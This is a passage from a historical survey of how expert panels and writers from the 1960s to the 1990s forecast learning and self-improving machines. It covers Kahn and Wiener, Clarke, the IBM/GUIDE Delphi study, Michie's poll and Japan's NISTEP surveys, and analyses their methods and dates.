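Unlike I. J. Good, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had working programs of their own. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic by using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. They extrapolated from such early successes, but had no series of measurements to show how long the remaining work would take. The Logic Theorist was evidence that computers could prove theorems that people had already proved. It gave little guidance on whether important new theorems were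 five or fifty years away, so their ten-year forecast was a judgement.

Simon and Newell also did not say that the machines themselves would cause the rapid increase in ability. Business journalists of the period expected it to come from researchers. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article in *Fortune*, reported the fear that computers would become intelligent enough to reduce most people to an inferior role. He wrote that a computer could already learn "after a fashion", and based the fear on the probability that artificial-intelligence research would improve it enormously. One can forecast very able machines on such grounds without relying on Good's argument.

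### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known scenario work of the decade also leaves out self-improvement. Herman Kahn began his career at RAND. According to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned from military strategy to long-term forecasting in the mid-1960s. He and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*. They described the list as areas in which innovation would "almost certainly occur" by the end of the century.

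The word "learning" appears twice in the list, both times about people, who would learn with the help of chemicals that improve memory or through computerised lessons at home. Other items cover automation in management, and robots and machines "slaved" to humans. Item 76 comes closest to an intelligent machine. It predicts widespread use of computers for translation, medical diagnosis, design and other professional work and, "to some degree", as a general intellectual collaborator. This resembles the idea of computers as colleagues that had surprised RAND's organisers. However, a computer could design things or collaborate with people without improving itself.

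Kahn and Wiener extrapolated trends in population, national income and other measurable quantities to build a "surprise-free" projection, one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. They did not derive their list of a hundred innovations from these trends, so the items are bare judgements. All the items share a deadline thirty-three years away, and none has its own year or probability. Kahn and Wiener included the last fifty partly to show how easily anyone could compile such a list.

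Their book of the same year, *The Year 2000*, says more about intelligent machines. In it, Kahn and Wiener did extrapolate from the rapid growth of computer capacity, and concluded that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass some of people's most distinctively human intellectual abilities. This reasoning is weak in its step from capacity to ability, because programmers with more memory available still have to work out how to write the program. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, noted that Kahn and Wiener separated probable developments from less likely ones. They put "true" artificial intelligence among the less likely. Forecasters who thought it unlikely and wanted to avoid surprises had little reason to discuss what such a machine would build next.

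### Clarke's chain reaction

Arthur C. Clarke, who had answered RAND's questionnaires, brought Good's argument to a much larger audience with *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in December 1968. He wrote that once machines became intelligent there would be "a kind of chain reaction, because the machines will rapidly improve themselves". He expected ultraintelligent machines to replace merely intelligent ones within a few computer generations, each of which might by then last only a few months.

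Clarke forecast the speed of the chain reaction but did not say what year it would begin, offering only loose limits. He thought that well before the late twenty-first century, employers would have no use for the talents of even superior people, and that many of his readers might live to see a society based on full unemployment.

Clarke took his reasoning from others. He cited Good and quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". Minsky's remark supports the claim that machines would overtake people, but not that they would do so within months. Clarke gave no evidence for such short generations, so the speed of his chain reaction is an unsupported judgement, as is Good's date of 1978.

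Each retelling also lost some detail. Clarke repeated Good's line about the last invention without the condition that the machine be docile, although he quoted Good's warning that building it would be playing with fire. In January 1969 a computing magazine reprinted an extract that kept the chain reaction but cut the passage about generations lasting a few months. Its readers learned that machines would rapidly improve themselves, but not when this would start or how fast it would happen.

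### Why panels rarely voted on self-improvement

No document from these exercises explains why the organisers did not ask about self-improvement. RAND's dropped item on machines as the most significant intelligence on earth came close to this subject, but it concerned how capable machines would become.

Several writers noticed that the subject received little serious attention. Good found it curious that people rarely made his point outside science fiction. Clarke complained that very few studies of computers' social effects considered machines with superior intellects. He blamed the speed of change, which left specialists barely time to think about the present, and the obvious stupidity of existing computers, which created a false sense of security. The sociologist Daniel Bell led the commission whose discussions Daedalus published. At a 1965 meeting, he remarked that speculation about the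 future had been respectable only in science fiction, and that people had hooted at Helmer when he first suggested long-range forecasting.

Fear of ridicule may have made organisers cautious, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because RAND's science panel kept telepathy on its final chart.

The idea may have had too few advocates. RAND's items came from the panel members, so one of them had to think of self-improvement for it to be included. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier authors who discussed an intelligence explosion or related ideas, and the only ones from before 1980 are Turing, Good and the mathematician John von Neumann. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Clarke, but it suggests the group was small. Good's 1962 essay was in print when RAND's study began, but his better-known paper was not. Clarke could have proposed the item, but the RAND report does not match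 proposals to names.

The form of the question is a more likely obstacle, though this too is conjecture. A Delphi item asks for the year of a single development. Good's argument concerns both when a machine that can outdo human designers will arrive and how long it will then take to produce something much better. Only the first question fits a Delphi item. The second depends on the first, so a respondent who answers "never" to the first has no date to start from. Some of RAND's automation panel had answered "never" to the dropped item, so asking what such a machine would build next would have drawn even fewer usable answers from an already small group. Surveys since 2010 have avoided this problem by asking respondents to suppose that human-level machines exist and to estimate how quickly far more capable ones would follow.

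## What did computer specialists and AI researchers forecast between 1968 and 1973?

Clarke had set no date for his chain reaction, but people who bought and built computers needed dates for planning. In 1970 a panel of IBM staff and customers expected systems that relied on programs "capable of learning on the basis of experience" to come into use in about 1981–85. Soon afterwards, Donald Michie polled AI researchers, whose median forecast put computers with the intelligence of an adult human fifty years away.

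### How IBM and its customers made their forecast

IBM ran its study jointly with GUIDE International, an association of organisations that used IBM computers. Wylie wrote in *Study of Advanced Applications* that planners usually projected past trends, which did not help them forecast new uses of computers. The organisers therefore asked the panel what users would want to do with computers, when they would do it, and what capabilities they would need. They told the panel to disregard technical limits as far as possible.

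Most of the panelists managed or used computers and did no research on machine intelligence. Of the sixty-one who let Wylie print their names, many worked for IBM, and others came from firms such as Eastern Air Lines, Mobil, Ford, Reader's Digest and the First National Bank of Chicago. Two listed a university as their employer, and none listed an AI laboratory. Wylie grouped the applications into twenty areas, from agriculture to utilities, and AI was not one of them.

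The panel answered four questionnaires. The first listed 57 new uses of computers, and respondents added 77 more. The organisers kept 108 of these 134 applications through the whole study. In the second round, respondents estimated the dates by which each application had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening. They also named the capabilities each application would need, and the final list had 77 capabilities. The third and fourth rounds followed the usual Delphi pattern of feedback and revision.

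Many of the items were more exact than RAND's. An item about shops debiting customers' bank accounts at the till specified 20 per cent of metropolitan areas, and one about a computer service advising farmers on what to grow specified 1 per cent of farmers. Anyone could later check by counting whether such events had happened. The dates were less exact, because respondents ticked a period instead of naming a year. The last three choices were 1981–85, "later" and "never", so someone who expected an event in 1986 gave the same answer as someone who expected it in 2200.

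The organisers also asked how valuable each application would be, and dropped those that scored badly. One of these was a home service that would arrange games of bridge or chess and could join in as a player. On a scale up to five, the panel rated its impact on society at 1.17 and its usefulness to the public at 1.02. Samuel had used a board game because it let him study learning in a simple setting, but the panel was judging games as a consumer product and had no reason to consider their value for research.

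### Computers that design and theorise by 1985

Wylie used the answers to describe how the world would look in 1985. More than one family in a hundred would have a computer terminal at home, and some factories would run almost without people. Their robots would have the senses and manual skill of human workers, and a factory's central computer could change the robots' jobs on demand.

Such a factory might even accept orders for products that nobody had designed yet. A computer system would design the product from the customer's requirements, using design rules, engineering data and earlier designs. It would then write the manufacturing specifications and the instructions for the machines. Wylie called this creative engineering design, and expected computers to be creative in management and science too. Management systems would draw up strategic plans using models of the firm and the economy,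 while scientific systems would follow research plans and results and develop hypotheses about the principles behind them. The idea of computers as colleagues had surprised RAND's organisers, but six years later IBM and its customers were forecasting that computers would do this kind of work.

Wylie acknowledged this picture was subjective but thought the panel's answers justified it. He was highly confident in the dates themselves because the respondents had exchanged views and revised their estimates. Dalkey's experiments at RAND give a reason to be less sure, since people who answered the same questions twice converged about as much without feedback as with it.

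A system could do everything in Wylie's picture without learning. Suppose a design program combines a motor, a valve and a casing into a pump that no engineer has drawn. If it handles the next order by the same rules, it hasn't learned anything from the first. It would learn if it recorded which pumps failed in use and used that record to change its later designs. To improve itself in a stronger sense, it would have to design a better design program.

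Wylie did not mention computers among the products that his design systems create for customers, although many of his respondents worked for the world's best-known computer manufacturer. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that can design machines. The panel forecast most of the elements of Good's argument on a fifteen-year timetable, but no one connected them.

The report contains a forecast of self-programming. Wylie expected programs to take on functions that people had thought only human intelligence could perform, and wrote that one major use of this ability would be to relieve the burden of programming. Many of the complex systems in the forecast would need software that automatically generated programs and decided how to organise databases. He presented this as a practical requirement, because customers wanted more software than programmers could easily write.

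*Annotated Bibliography on Technological Forecasting* (Gray and Nagy, 1974) summarises several forecasts by Isaac Auerbach, a computer consultant who did not expect software to advance so quickly. He expected processors to become faster and cheaper, but thought software's problems would continue because its developers lacked an engineering tradition like that of hardware designers. He gave the example of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, which had taken five years to evolve after the hardware. If people did not yet have a reliable method of writing large programs, they would have found it hard to give one to a machine.

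### Programs that learn from experience

Wylie's chapter on advanced capabilities comes closest to giving a date for learning machines. It covers abilities that computers in 1970 lacked or had only in rudimentary form, three of which together lead to a learning program.

Wylie called the simplest one multi-attribute pattern matching. A program would compare lists of features and find the best match. His example was laying out the pieces of a dress pattern on a bolt of cloth. He thought people do this easily because they look at the whole pattern, while a computer of the time had to compare elements in sequence. The panel wanted pattern matching for jobs such as identifying fingerprints, assessing loan applications and supporting doctors' decisions.

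A discovery system would search files for similar patterns and form a hypothesis about what caused the similarity. It would then search further to confirm or reject the hypothesis, while a human investigator watched and steered. The panel wanted such systems for seven applications. In oceanography, for example, a program might notice that catches of a certain fish fell in several places after the water warmed. It could propose temperature as the cause, then look for warm waters where the catch had stayed the same.

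Wylie used the term "heuristic programming" for the ability to create programs that learn from experience. He saw it as an extension of discovery systems. A program would store the patterns that had worked, form a hypothesis about what successful patterns had in common, and select the best one for each new situation. His example was general-purpose robots that people would train by moving them by hand through the necessary motions.

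A robot can follow this kind of training without learning very much. If a worker guides its arm from a conveyor belt to a box and the robot repeats that path a thousand times, it has only recorded a movement. To do more, it would have to generalise, for instance by still picking up the part when it lay a few centimetres to one side. Wylie's description suggests he meant a robot that could generalise, because the program was to choose among stored patterns according to the situation. However, the panel rated a short phrase, and a respondent could have approved it with a robot that only repeats movements in mind.

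This was machine learning in the same sense as Samuel's checkers program. The stored patterns would accumulate, but Wylie did not suggest that a program would find a better way to store or select them. He came a step closer to RAND's IQ machine when he wrote that pattern matching and discovery systems, taken to their limit, could answer typical IQ-test questions, such as an analogy that asks what goes with "path" as "ship" goes with "wake". He mentioned only "respectable scores" and gave no separate date.

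The organisers had considered a separate item on machine discovery, describing a system that could, with human help, discover the principles governing complex systems and natural phenomena. They belatedly decided that it belonged among the required capabilities and dropped it from the list of applications, so it never went through all four rounds as a development with its own date.

### What the panel actually dated

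No questionnaire asked when a program would first learn from experience. Respondents gave dates for applications and separately rated how important each capability would be to them. The figures for a capability therefore show when the applications that needed it were due. Two applications called for heuristic programming, automated robots and automated traffic control. These are the combined answers:

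| Period | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 0% |
| 1975–77 | 1.0% |
| 1978–80 | 32.3% |
| 1981–85 | 45.5% |
| Later | 18.2% |
| Never | 0% |
| Rated the capability as no use | 3.0% |

The percentages fit a total of 99 answers, or about fifty for each application. Leaving out those who thought the capability would be no use, 97 per cent of the answers remain, so the median is the point at which the running total reaches 48.5 per cent. By the end of 1980 the total is 1.0 + 32.3 = 33.3 per cent. By the end of 1985 it is 33.3 + 45.5 = 78.8 per cent. The median therefore falls in 1981–85. If the answers were spread evenly through that period, it would fall

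5 × (48.5 − 33.3) / 45.5 ≈ 1.7

years after the start of 1981, in late 1982. On the same assumption, the middle half of the answers would run from early 1980 to early 1985. The respondents ticked boxes several years wide, so these figures are only a way of comparing the panel with others that gave exact years.

On this reading, the GUIDE panel of IBM and its customers was a few years more optimistic than RAND's, whose median for computers with "motivation by education" was 1986. The gap doesn't mean much, because RAND's panel forecast a date for the mass production of learning computers, while the GUIDE panel forecast dates for robots and traffic systems that would need to learn.

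Respondents disagreed about whether robots would need to learn. In 46.5 per cent of the answers they called heuristic programming necessary, in another 34.3 per cent they called it a definite asset, and in the rest they rated it lower. An engineer could reasonably expect factory robots in 1982 but think that people would program every movement, and that date still went into the table under a lower rating for learning. The median date among answers that called learning necessary is also in 1981–85, so the disagreement did not greatly affect the timing.

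The questionnaires also gave no standard for how well a program should learn. A robot that adjusted to a slightly misplaced part would have met the description, and so would one that could learn any job in the factory. For features such as memory or the number of terminals, by contrast, the organisers suggested a quantity and let respondents multiply or divide it by ten. A system to defend against a hundred missiles, for example, needed a computer that could carry out a billion instructions a second.

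Most respondents thought their forecast dates depended on more than cheaper or faster computers. The organisers had given them graphs of future computer price and performance and asked whether a change in these curves would alter their dates. For automated design, 26.5 per cent said it would, and for automated robots, 20 per cent did. Both figures were higher than for many of the other applications. The panel would have given limited support to Kahn and Wiener, who had reasoned from growth in computer capacity to human-level ability.

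Wylie himself was cautious about learning programs. He described the applications that needed the three capabilities, as a group, as "visionary" and wrote that they would require breakthroughs. His picture of 1985 leaves out that caution and shows creative systems in use. Few people would have been able to compare the two passages, because IBM kept the extended report, with its new analysis of capabilities, confidential. Readers outside the company could learn from an earlier summary, sent to the respondents and IBM's customers, that computers would design products and form hypotheses, but they could not see most of the detail on what this would require.

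### Agreement among computer specialists

Repeated questioning brought the panel's forecasts closer together. The quartile range narrowed for 85 of the 108 applications and stayed the same for the other 23, but the median moved to a different period in only seven cases.

Wylie expected a quartile range to be about as long as the time until the median date, as Gordon and Helmer had found at RAND. All but one of the applications had a range that short or shorter. The questionnaire's format helped narrow the ranges, because everyone who ticked 1981–85 counted as agreeing exactly, even if some had 1981 in mind and others 1985. The ranges also don't show how far into the future the "later" answers stretched.

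Wylie then checked whether experts answered differently. Respondents rated their own expertise for each application, and he compared the experts' median and range with the whole group's in 652 cases. The medians were the same in 555 cases and never differed by more than one period in the others. He concluded that expertise made little difference and used the group's answers throughout.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, since many of the experts had been generous in calling themselves experts. Judging by people's jobs, Wylie counted two specialists in computer-assisted research, but 17 respondents called themselves experts in it. For office work, he counted none, but 37 respondents claimed expertise. He also compared the experts with a group that included them, which made large differences less likely. And one period could mean five years, which is long for a forecast that reaches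 only fifteen years ahead.

The comparison does not show whether the experts gave earlier or later dates when they disagreed with the whole group. Wylie's detailed results include one example, a career-planning application that would match an employee's personality, abilities and ambitions to jobs. It would need the pattern matching on which his discovery systems were built. The whole group's median was 1978–80, but the self-described experts' median was one period later, 1981–85. The two medians were the same for seven other applications for farms, airlines and business. One later median is not enough to show that experts were generally more cautious.

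Wylie also compared his results with those of two other Delphi studies. One, by the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in Connecticut, was examining the risks of computer systems for Skandia, a Swedish insurance company, and had finished three rounds. The consultancy Parsons and Williams ran the other in 1968, with only two rounds. Its panel members had attended FILE 68, an international seminar in Denmark on organising computer files, and its forecasts ran from 1968 to 2000. Bjerrum reported its results in the journal *Futures*.

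Wylie compared 21 applications that appeared in his own study and in at least one of the others. They include shopping without cheques, lessons by computer at home, automatic landings and automated roads. He found considerable agreement, and took it as evidence that his panel and method were sound. The agreement does show that his results did not depend on one unusual group of people, but the dates could still have been wrong. Specialists in computer files and in business computing read similar journals and met similar salesmen, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

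None of the 21 applications was itself a learning machine. The closest were automated design, which in the GUIDE study needed a discovery system, and automated traffic control, which needed a program that learned. A panelist could predict a date for either without thinking about how it would work. One engineer might picture traffic lights that follow a fixed rush-hour plan, while another pictures lights that learn a better plan from each day's jams. If both answered "1980", their forecasts would look like agreement even though they had different systems in mind.

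Wylie also checked his panel's forecasts against published news. The panel expected robots in 1981–85, but business magazines had reported in 1970 that assembly-line robots were ready to build a new General Motors car, the Vega. Wylie wrote that pilot projects like this one made his dates appear conservative. However, the panel pictured robots with human-like senses, so it had good reason to expect them later than machines that performed fixed movements.

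### Bernstein's forecast for the US Navy

The US Navy had similar planning problems because it had to supply a worldwide fleet. In January 1969, George Bernstein produced *A Fifteen-Year Forecast of Information-Processing Technology* for its Naval Supply Systems Command, looking ahead to about 1984. In a passage that Gray and Nagy quote, Bernstein explained that industry and government had spent enormous sums on research and development over the previous twenty-five years, and managers hoped forecasting would help them monitor and anticipate the growth of technology.

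In 1971 Bernstein and Lawrence Feidelman followed this with *Data Processing Forecast 80*. They complained that managers accepted forecasting only grudgingly, and urged them to make it part of ordinary planning. They were concerned with people who would have to order equipment, train staff and replace old systems.

Gray and Nagy compiled their bibliography for the US Social Security Administration, to help it judge which computers would be available for future programmes. It covers more than a hundred works, mostly published between 1968 and 1973. Their descriptions of forecasts for the computer industry focus on memory chips, magnetic storage, terminals, communications and software, which an agency could budget for, unlike a computer that might one day improve itself.

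They also warned readers to find out how a forecaster had reached a result before trusting it. Their example was a prediction, made when the Univac I, one of the first commercial computers, was launched, that the whole market would be six machines. The warning applies to optimistic forecasts too. Sales figures gave specialists good evidence about the next generation of equipment, but no information about when a program would learn to form scientific hypotheses.

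### What AI researchers were asked

AI researchers had their own Delphi study in 1973, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), who worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute in California, presented it at the third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, the field's main international meeting.

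They first divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each area might make possible. AI experts then estimated dates for a prototype and a commercial version of each product. The experts also judged whether the products' applications and effects on society were possible and desirable.

The two dates separate questions that earlier panels had tended to combine. Suppose a laboratory builds a working robot in 1980 that learns to sort post by watching a clerk, but it costs more than twenty clerks and breaks down every week, so no post office buys one until 1992. A respondent could have forecast both dates correctly. Under RAND's wording, which required machines to come off a production line, the answer would be close to 1992. An item in the GUIDE style might have asked when 20 per cent of post offices would use the robot, which could take until 2000. If these dates were compared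 as forecasts of the same event, one panel would look more optimistic only because it was asked about an earlier stage.

Firschein and colleagues also differed from IBM's organisers by devising the list of products themselves, whereas the GUIDE panel had proposed more than half of its own applications. An organiser who knows the research can describe a product precisely enough for other researchers to judge it. But the list then starts from a few people's ideas of where the field is going, and experts who estimate dates for those products are not predicting that the field's most important results will be among them.

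Firschein and colleagues wrote that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They still thought the subject urgent, because computer applications were becoming more sophisticated and influential and society needed to understand what machine intelligence could and could not do. Unlike Good, who had been interested in what would follow once machines surpassed people, they were interested in the effects of machines that remained far less intelligent than people.

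The conference also devoted three sessions to AI's funding, applications and impact, and *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) welcomed them, together with the Delphi study, as a timely burst of attention. Researchers now had to explain to governments and the public what their work was for. Dated forecasts of products would have helped them do this, which may have given experts a reason to make the dates encouraging. But they also had a reason to be careful, because they would still be working in the field when the earliest dates arrived.

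Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI and published the results in *Nature* in 1973. He asked how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. The median answer was fifty years, or about 2022.

This was a poll, not a Delphi study, so respondents answered independently. The question was also much broader than the GUIDE panel's. It specified a level of ability but not how a machine would reach it. Respondents did not have to decide whether people would write the necessary knowledge into the machine or educate it as Turing had proposed, and they did not estimate when the first useful learning program would appear.

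Some AI specialists still regarded learning as a distant goal. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, reviewed the field's prospects in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983), a collection for an international institute in Austria. She listed learning among the especially hard problems for long-range research. Programs that summarised news stories relied on outlines that people had written, one for earthquakes and another for hijackings, and she did not expect great success within ten years in getting programs to learn new ones themselves.

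Boden also pointed to an obstacle to self-improvement. The expert systems of the time, which applied rules taken from human specialists, had no overall representation of their own problem-solving, so they could not monitor it or adjust its structure. By then the GUIDE panel's middle date for systems that needed learning programs had arrived.

### Did the people closest to the research give later dates?

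The table sets the GUIDE panel's nearest items beside Michie's. The GUIDE medians are periods because respondents ticked periods.

| Study | Panel | Item | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE/IBM, 1970 | Computer users and IBM staff; 99 answers about two applications | Systems that need "programs capable of learning on the basis of experience" | 1981–85 | Middle half between 1978–80 and 1981–85; 18% later |
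| GUIDE/IBM, 1970 | Computer users and IBM staff; 61 answers | Career planning by "matching personality traits, basic capabilities, ambitions, education and training" to jobs | 1978–80 | Middle half between 1978–80 and 1981–85; 21% later or never |
| GUIDE/IBM, 1970 | 28 self-described experts from the same panel | The same career-planning system | 1981–85 | 18% later or never |
| Michie, published 1973 | 67 computer scientists in or near AI | Computers with intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 | At least half said fifty years or more |

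Michie's researchers gave a date about forty years later than the GUIDE panel's, but they were forecasting a far more capable machine. The same person could have expected factories to use trainable robots in 1982 and no machine with adult intelligence until 2022, so the gap in the table does not by itself show that AI researchers were more cautious.

RAND's IQ machine is a somewhat better comparison because it also required a high level of ability. RAND's mixed panel expected it by 1990, 32 years before the median date in Michie's poll. Passing a test is easier than matching an adult's general ability, but respondents in 1964 may have treated the test as a sign of broader intelligence. To the extent that they did, the researchers who knew the difficulties best appear to have expected slower progress.

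The evidence within IBM's panel supports the same conclusion only weakly, through the experts' later date for career planning. In a fair test, both kinds of expert would have answered the same precisely worded question in the same year. The question could have been when a factory would first use a robot that learned a new assembly job from a single demonstration, with separate dates for a prototype and for commercial use. An IBM customer would have known how much a factory might pay for such a robot, and an AI researcher would have known how far existing programs were from learning that way.

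## What did foresight programmes from the 1970s to the 2000s forecast?

In 1971 Japan's Science and Technology Agency began a national Delphi survey, which it repeated about every five years. The organisers put some items to successive panels in the same words, and so came closer to a fair test of forecasts than RAND or IBM had. In the edition published in 1997, 151 people considered software that could "rewrite itself into an even more advanced program", and only 11 per cent thought it would never exist. The repeated items give less reason for confidence, because the forecast dates for those about computers had become more than three years later, on average, since the previous edition about five years before.

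### Japan's national panels

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, took charge of the series with the fifth edition. NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) gives the size of each survey up to then:

| Edition | Year of survey | Items | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1971 | 644 | 2,482 |
| Second | 1976 | 656 | 1,316 |
| Third | 1982 | 800 | 1,727 |
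| Fourth | 1986 | 1,071 | 2,007 |
| Fifth | 1991 | 1,149 | 2,385 |

These panels were far larger than RAND's, which had 82 members in all. But the items ranged from cancer to space stations, and each one went to only a fraction of the respondents. In the 1997 edition, an item about computers typically received between 100 and 200 answers in the second round.

The membership was also steadier than RAND's. In 1991 the organisers approached 3,334 people, of whom 2,781 answered the first questionnaire, according to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, a summary of the results. Only those 2,781 were sent the second questionnaire, so nobody could join halfway through, as RAND's volunteers had. Of the 2,385 who replied to it, 37 per cent worked for companies, 36 per cent for universities, and most of the rest for public research institutes and similar bodies.

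The Japanese organisers used two rounds instead of four, and NISTEP does not mention any exchange of reasons between respondents. One person's argument would therefore have had little chance to change many dates.

### Explaining the brain before copying it

In 1991 the panels looked ahead thirty years, to 2020. They expected about 80 per cent of all items to happen between 2001 and 2010, but most of those on human thought came later:

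| Item in the 1991 survey | Forecast year |
|---|---|
| Explanation of human memory, recognition and learning, with models for use in computers | 2010 |
| Explanation of how the brain encodes and retrieves memories | 2017 |
| Artificial brain of about 10,000 cells, based on how the brain's nerves connect | 2017 |
| Explanation of how the activity of neurons relates to thinking | 2018 |
| Explanation of human decision-making from the brain's chemistry and physics | 2020 |
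| Explanation of how the brain reasons logically | 2020 |

The wording of several items implies that scientists would first find out how people learn and think, and engineers would then build intelligent machines from those findings. Good had expected a similar route, but Samuel had built a learning program without any theory of how people learn checkers. The 2010 item also requires an explanation of human learning, so a computer that learned very well by a different method would not satisfy it.

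Taken literally, the first two dates in the table mean that computers would have models of human memory seven years before anyone could explain how the brain stores and retrieves a memory. A respondent could defend this order by saying that a rough model is enough for a computer. The two dates may also have come from different panels, since NISTEP divided the survey into sixteen fields and life science was separate from electronics.

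The last two dates also need careful interpretation because the forecast period ended in 2020. A date of 2020 shows that respondents thought the achievement remote, but gives little idea of how remote. NISTEP warned that the forecast for the artificial brain might change because nobody yet knew the basic principles.

The panel gave earlier dates to items that needed no theory of the brain. It expected that by 2002 engineers would have software that could design a chip from a high-level description, a modest case of a machine helping to design machines. By 2009, it expected them to be able to check large programs quickly enough to deliver them free of errors.

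### Software that rewrites itself

NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) includes the most direct item on self-improvement in any of the exercises described so far. The item describes software that would use "sensory and learning functions" to turn itself into a more advanced program. This software would have to learn, write programs and improve itself, while RAND's and IBM's items about learning had required only the ability to learn.

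The item does not require recursive self-improvement, because a single successful rewrite would satisfy it. The organisers also did not define "more advanced". One respondent might have pictured a program that tries ten ways of sorting its files each night and keeps the fastest, while another might have pictured a program that invents a successor its programmers could not understand.

NISTEP recorded how many respondents thought that each item "will not be realized" and how many did not know. These figures allow a comparison between the self-rewriting software and other items on learning, design and thought:

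| Item in the 1997 survey | Second-round answers | Will not be realised | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-recognition chips with learning functions that identify different speakers | 217 | 1% | 3% |
| Automatic design of high-performance chips from a specification | 172 | 2% | 4% |
| Robots that sense their surroundings and make their own decisions | 128 | 6% | 6% |
| Robots that find and repair their own faults | 111 | 6% | 5% |
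| Software that rewrites itself into a more advanced program | 151 | 11% | 7% |
| Knowledge bases that stay consistent through automatic learning | 145 | 13% | 7% |
| Explanation of human creativity, usable in computer science | 123 | 21% | 9% |
| "Artificial intelligence chip" that understands and shares human emotions | 162 | 22% | 10% |

Few respondents doubted that a chip would learn to tell speakers apart. They were almost as sure about the automatic design of chips, although a machine that designs chips would do part of the work that Good expected of an ultraintelligent one. They had more doubts about software that rewrites itself, but no more than about a store of knowledge that learns and keeps its facts consistent. They evidently did not consider self-improvement far harder than machine learning. They had the most doubts about items concerning creativity and feeling.

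About 82 per cent of the panel neither ruled out the self-rewriting software nor said they did not know. NISTEP's results table marks their expected date on a scale from 2001 to 2026, without printing the year. Makoto Arisawa, who wrote the commentary on the software items, did not discuss this one. He wrote that artificial intelligence was as important as ever but had lost its central place to the internet and multimedia. He did comment on the item on human creativity, calling its date somewhat pessimistic.

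The organisers also asked about possible harm. For the self-rewriting software, 17 per cent of respondents foresaw adverse effects on safety and 25 per cent foresaw adverse effects on morals, culture or society. The latter figure was 50 per cent for the chip that shares emotions and 67 per cent for computers that read information stored in the brain. More respondents foresaw adverse effects on safety from a system for detecting viruses and automatically producing "vaccines" against them (36 per cent) than from the self-rewriting software. Good and Clarke had thought that a machine able to improve itself might escape human control, but not many respondents expressed that fear here.

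NISTEP separated out the answers of respondents with a high degree of expertise in each item. Of the 31 specialists on self-rewriting software, 10 per cent said it would never exist, almost the same proportion as in the whole group. Specialists were less doubtful than the whole group about the learning knowledge base (8 per cent against 13) and about creativity (10 per cent against 21). The creativity comparison is very weak, because there were only ten specialists and the 10 per cent is one person. Still, these figures do not suggest that specialists were more sceptical than respondents as a whole. People who work on a problem have usually decided that it can be solved, though they may still expect the work to take a long time.

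### Did the dates recede?

Of the 79 items on information technology in the 1997 edition, 14 had exactly the same wording as in 1991. Six of them show the pattern:

| Item | 1991 survey | 1997 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of human creativity, usable in computer science | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years later |
| Robots that find and repair their own faults | 2011 | 2016 | 5 years later |
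| Robots that sense their surroundings and make their own decisions | 2012 | 2014 | 2 years later |
| Word processors that take dictation from any speaker | 2008 | 2011 | 3 years later |
| Checking methods that allow quick development of large, error-free programs | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years later |
| Automatic summaries of books and documents | 2010 | 2009 | 1 year earlier |

NISTEP published the two reports in 1992 and 1997. The forecast date for the creativity item moved later between them, but by less than five years, so the expected wait from publication fell from 28 years to 26. The wait for decision-making robots fell from 20 years to 17, and the wait for the self-repairing robot stayed at 19.

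For all 14 items, the average change was 3.4 years in about five. If that continued, each year that passed would bring an item closer by only about a third of a year,

1 − 3.4/5 ≈ 1/3,

so people would wait about sixty years for a machine that was twenty years away at the start. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since nothing guarantees a constant rate of delay. But it shows why a panel can report steady progress in every edition and still be badly wrong about the date. NISTEP noted a similar pattern earlier in the series, with later dates for all but one of the repeated items between the fourth survey and the fifth.

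Up to the fifth survey, "realisation" meant realisation in Japan unless the item specified otherwise. In the sixth, it meant realisation anywhere in the world. This change should have produced earlier dates or left them unchanged, because anything that happens in Japan also happens somewhere in the world. The delay might therefore have been greater under the old definition.

The 14 repeated items may, on the other hand, overstate how far dates receded in the survey as a whole, because the organisers have no reason to ask again about a development that arrived on time or early. About 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys did eventually happen at least in part, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

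Changes in wording make other items harder to compare across editions. The 1991 item on an "artificial brain" of 10,000 cells closely resembles a 1997 item on artificial "bio-nerve circuits" of the same size. An engineer might consider these the same device. But a respondent who went only by the wording could easily have expected a brain to think and a circuit only to carry signals, and would have had reason to forecast an earlier date for the circuit.

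### Whose progress were the panels forecasting?

German researchers began similar surveys in the early 1990s, with many of the same items as the Japanese ones. Fujio Sakauchi, NISTEP's director-general, expected interesting results from comparing the two countries' answers. Britain ran its own survey in 1995.

Asking panels in two countries about the same item can show how much a forecast date depends on who answers, but the old Japanese definition of realisation complicates any comparison. In an invented example, Japanese experts expect a nursing robot in Japan in 2003, and German experts expect one in Germany in 2008. The two groups might agree completely about the technology and differ only because both expect Japanese firms to sell the robot first. In the 1991 survey, items on which respondents placed Japan ahead tended to have earlier dates, and NISTEP explained that many of these items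 were close to practical use.

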